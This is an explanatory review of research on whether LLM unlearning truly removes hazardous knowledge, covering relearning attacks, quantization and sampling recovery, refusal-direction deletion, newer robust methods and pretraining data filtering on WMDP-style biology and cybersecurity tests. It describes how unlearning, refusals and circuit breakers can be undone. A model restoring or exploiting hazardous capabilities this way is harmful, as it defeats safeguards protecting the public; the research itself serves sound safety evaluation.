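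The model that never learned the years is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing, because retraining also teaches a model how to take the test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A model that knew no biology could therefore improve from 25% to 46% just by learning to choose the longest answer.

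Failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

### Pretrained facts and invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger ran this test with four sets of facts, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The first set contained the years of twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain and the release of Pac-Man. The second came from the general knowledge test MMLU, and the third came from WMDP, which the researchers cut from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlaps. The model had learned these three sets in pretraining. The fourth set paired random names with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning.

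The study compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. It did not test refusals, "I don't know" training or NPO, so it does not directly compare refusal wordings. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining used 628 multiple-choice questions and testing used 157 others.

The paper measures

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

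on the held-out questions. For pretrained facts, it was at least 88% with every method. This measure does not subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, or 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. That is still most of the knowledge.

Even when RMU unlearning was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining brought back the years in which historical events happened. The need to protect other knowledge therefore can't be the main reason the facts survived.

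With the invented birthdays, by contrast, recovery rates were below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers, though still high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Since the original model can't score above 100%, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of at least 31.2%. Rates below 35% are close to that level, so the two methods left almost no knowledge that the test could detect.

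An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining did recover the unlearned facts, but its birthday data accidentally listed a few names more than once with different birth years. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger corrected the data and repeated the experiment. Most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers disappeared.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the test is unable to detect birthdays. The researchers taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then used gradient difference on only the second half to unlearn them. Unlearning couldn't change the first half, so the knowledge had to remain there. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

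Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Random pairs of names and years might also be easier to remove because nothing connects them, although the exact years of unrelated historical events have little in common either, and retraining brought those back.

This is a problem for tests based on TOFU, because models learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning too. Much of the evidence on NPO and "I don't know" training comes from such tests. They may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for dangerous knowledge learned in pretraining, although the birthday evidence comes from only one dataset.

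### Answers that were absent from the retraining data

Retraining can bring back even facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's authors. They then retrained it on other questions about those authors, leaving out every mention of certain book titles. After unlearning, the model gave the title of one author's book, *Le Petit Sultan*, as "Tensor Law", but after retraining it gave the right title again. The title was invented, so nobody could have guessed it from the author's other books.

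The model recovered more than 70% of the missing titles after brief unlearning and fewer after longer unlearning. The length of unlearning may partly explain why the birthday results were different. The retraining data also concerned the same authors, whereas one person's birthday has no connection to another's.

The researchers then tried retraining on public information. For WMDP, they used general material related to the questions that didn't contain the answers, and a language model scored the retrained models' answers from 1 to 10. In a separate test, they made a model memorise and then unlearn an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, and retrained it on general facts about the characters. They measured how closely its continuations matched the novel, where 1 is a perfect match. Each cell gives the score after unlearning, then after retraining:

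| Method | WMDP, Zephyr-7B | WMDP, Llama-3-8B | Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.92 | 3.69 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.27, 6.20 | 2.41, 4.00 | 0.19, 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29, 6.13 | 1.00, 3.03 | 0.23, 0.53 |
| NPO | 1.29, 4.97 | 1.38, 3.47 | 0.03, 0.72 |

The Harry Potter result is more convincing because a model can't learn to continue a passage nearly word for word from general facts about the characters. The WMDP scores are harder to interpret. Gradient ascent had left Zephyr writing gibberish, so retraining on any fluent text might have improved its scores. After gradient ascent and retraining, both models even scored above their originals. Without a comparison model that had never learned the material, the researchers couldn't separate recovered knowledge from recovered fluency.

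For RMU, the result depended on the format. Retraining easily restored multiple-choice answers but did not restore the ability to complete sentences.

An experiment with lists of names suggests how missing words can return. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn them. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" next, although the retraining data never contained that name. After the longest retraining, it did so in 100% of tests when the original data had contained seven copies of the pair, 97% with five copies, 23% with three, and none with one.

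Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them. Training could have a similar effect on a dangerous answer if it mainly suppresses the opening words. Once retraining makes those words likely again, the model can go on to produce the rest of the answer.

### Questions of the same form

Retraining can bring back forgotten facts even when the new data is about a different topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences mattered more than their topic. Earlier work had reported that closely related text recovered the most, but those datasets were larger, so the model also trained on them for more steps. When the researchers equalised the steps, most of the advantage disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

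They then made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the full names of ten TOFU authors, using gradient ascent, NPO or a third method. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of *different* authors, so it had the same form as the forgotten questions but none of the answers. To compare two strings, the paper uses

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

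By this measure, "born in 1948" and "born in 1962" have a similarity of 0.83, because two of their twelve characters differ. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.23 for the other set.

Retraining on questions about different authors consistently brought back more names than retraining on the other set, whose text included the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other set brought back none. A model can evidently be retrained to write a name and still fail to give it in reply to the question it was trained not to answer. Retraining on similar questions seems to undo a general tendency not to answer questions of that form.

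Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set in varied ways before unlearning made the facts harder to bring back. It also sped up forgetting and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Varying the openings of refusals has a similar benefit, but in this study the questions vary and there is no target text.

The evidence for "I don't know" training is weaker. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained Llama 2 models on TOFU's whole forget set. Models that had gone through "I don't know" training, gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the answers, while a model that had never seen the forget set learned them more slowly. This suggests the unlearned models had kept something that helped them relearn the answers. But the retraining data contained the answers, so the test can't separate remembered facts from newly learned ones.

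### Making knowledge harder to bring back

Some newer methods try to make unlearning survive retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, first examine how unlearning changes a model's activations on the text it is meant to forget. These activations vary in thousands of directions, but a few directions account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent and other common methods mainly change the activations along those few, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Changes along the directions with less variation last longer.

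Their theory approximates the share of a change that retraining reverses as

$$\text{recovery} \approx 1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where σ² is the variance along a direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ²*T* is 3 for a major direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. The formula describes how fast a change comes undone, so a slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. With 100 times as many steps, the formula would give 95% for the minor direction too, although the researchers argue separately that its changes would still be hard to reconstruct.

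Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), directs changes towards the minor directions. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by retraining on 80% of the forgotten questions and measuring accuracy on the rest. The best MCU version for biology combined it with two earlier techniques. One pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original direction, and the other, called CIR, filters the weight updates. Each pair of figures gives accuracy after unlearning, then after retraining:

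| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU after unlearning biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0%, 69.0% | 25.1%, 57.0% | 56.1% |
| NPO | 25.9%, 66.7% | 23.9%, 57.1% | 51.9% |
| RMU | 26.7%, 49.8% | 28.7%, 54.6% | 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0%, 48.7% | 28.8%, 53.9% | 46.5% |
| MCU with both earlier techniques | 22.8%, 26.4% | 25.9%, 31.6% | 64.5% |

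After retraining, the models treated with NPO and gradient ascent showed no sign of lasting removal. On biology, they even scored higher than the original model, which had not received the same retraining.

MCU accounts for only a small part of the large improvement in the last row. Without MCU, the same two techniques held accuracy after retraining to 29.7% on biology and 37.2% on cybersecurity. A different combination, also without MCU, did better on cybersecurity, at 28.5%. The biology data contained only 144 questions, and the held-out fifth had about 29, so differences of a few points there may be noise.

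NPO looks much better in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which made models forget 10% of a dataset and then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten part. Models that had unlearned with NPO recovered less than those that had used the other methods. With the paper's modified weight updates, the NPO models stayed close to a model trained only on the data to keep. Training such a model for comparison is practical only when the dataset is learned in fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to pretrained knowledge.

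A method can also seem to resist retraining because the researchers chose poor settings. Deeb and Roger tested a defence called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After a wide search over settings, retraining restored accuracy to the level they got by training the original model. For RMU, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a test in which ten unrelated examples were enough to restore most of the hazardous capabilities. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that recovery methods aimed at biology could also restore cybersecurity knowledge in models unlearned with RMU-like methods.

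### Recovery without retraining

Quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely, can undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place, so the change disappears.

In their 2026 benchmark, Qian and colleagues measured how many successfully unlearned questions a model could answer again after quantization. They also tried sampling answers at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest next token. For direct questions, the recovery rates were:

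| Model | Test | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sampling | 42.4% | 49.2% | 73.5% |
| | Quantization | 85.7% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Sampling | 18.0% | 29.8% | 32.1% |
| | Quantization | 79.7% | 82.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sampling | 82.6% | 39.0% | 33.7% |
| | Quantization | 77.7% | 86.9% | 17.9% |

Rounding can't add a fact to the weights, so the high rates for NPO and gradient ascent are strong evidence that the facts had survived. RMU did better on the two Qwen models, perhaps because its changes were large enough to survive rounding. But on Llama, sampling alone recovered nearly three quarters of the answers after RMU. Some of those could be lucky guesses, especially when a question has few plausible answers.

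### Does the refusal mechanism hold the knowledge back?

If unlearning works by making a model refuse, deleting the refusal direction from its activations should bring the knowledge back. In 2026 a researcher tried this on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP biology by different methods.

Only one of the six versions, a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, allowed a clean test. Deleting the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology accuracy didn't improve, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In ordinary RMU, deletion only partly reduced refusals. Gradient difference and two versions of NPO had damaged their models too badly for the test. The last version, trained with the "I don't know" method IDK+AP, already complied with most harmful requests, so it had few refusals to remove.

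In ILU-RMU, then, something other than the refusal mechanism was blocking the answers. This isn't very surprising, since RMU doesn't train a model to refuse. The same result would have been more informative for IDK+AP, which does train a model to refuse.

The same researcher also retrained all six models on school maths, which can't teach them biology. The original Llama scored 73.2% on the biology test. The other scores were:

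| Method | Biology before, after | MMLU before, after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1%, 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0%, 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8%, 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO, ILU variant | 27.2%, 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4%, 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| IDK+AP | 35.2%, 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |

RMU regained most of its biology score while its general knowledge declined slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the gain. ILU-RMU therefore still had biology knowledge that deleting its refusal direction had failed to reveal. With gradient difference, the biology and general knowledge scores both rose by almost 30 points, which suggests that retraining repaired a damaged model.

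The model trained with IDK+AP gained only 5 points after retraining on maths, but this doesn't show that IDK+AP had removed the knowledge, because the retraining may not have stopped the model from declining biology questions. The method's effects also vary between models. The Llama model that Gu and colleagues trained with IDK+AP scored about twice as high on the biology questions as this model did before retraining.

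The accuracy scores may overstate how much usable knowledge came back. In a separate test, the researcher deleted a different direction from the activations of the RMU and ILU-RMU models, then read samples of their explanations for answers that had become correct. Only 40% to 47% of these explanations supported the answer, and the others were contradictory, incoherent or unrelated. For answers that had been correct all along, the share was 60% to 63%, so much of the poor reasoning was there before the test. The NPO models still wrote incoherent text when their multiple-choice scores rose.

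### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues tested what retraining does when the knowledge is really absent by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list based on dangerous biology papers, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded.

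The filtered models scored no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their knowledge of other subjects did not suffer. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the defences the researchers had added to finished models could withstand.

The comparison with harmless retraining is even more useful for judging unlearning. Retraining the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not change their scores on dangerous biology. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles an already trained model's activations on dangerous text much as RMU does. Stock refusals also weaken after harmless training, so such training can undo a safeguard whether or not the safeguard teaches the model to produce particular wording.

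O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents with deliberately incorrect biology into the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This slowed retraining slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model. It also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passages.
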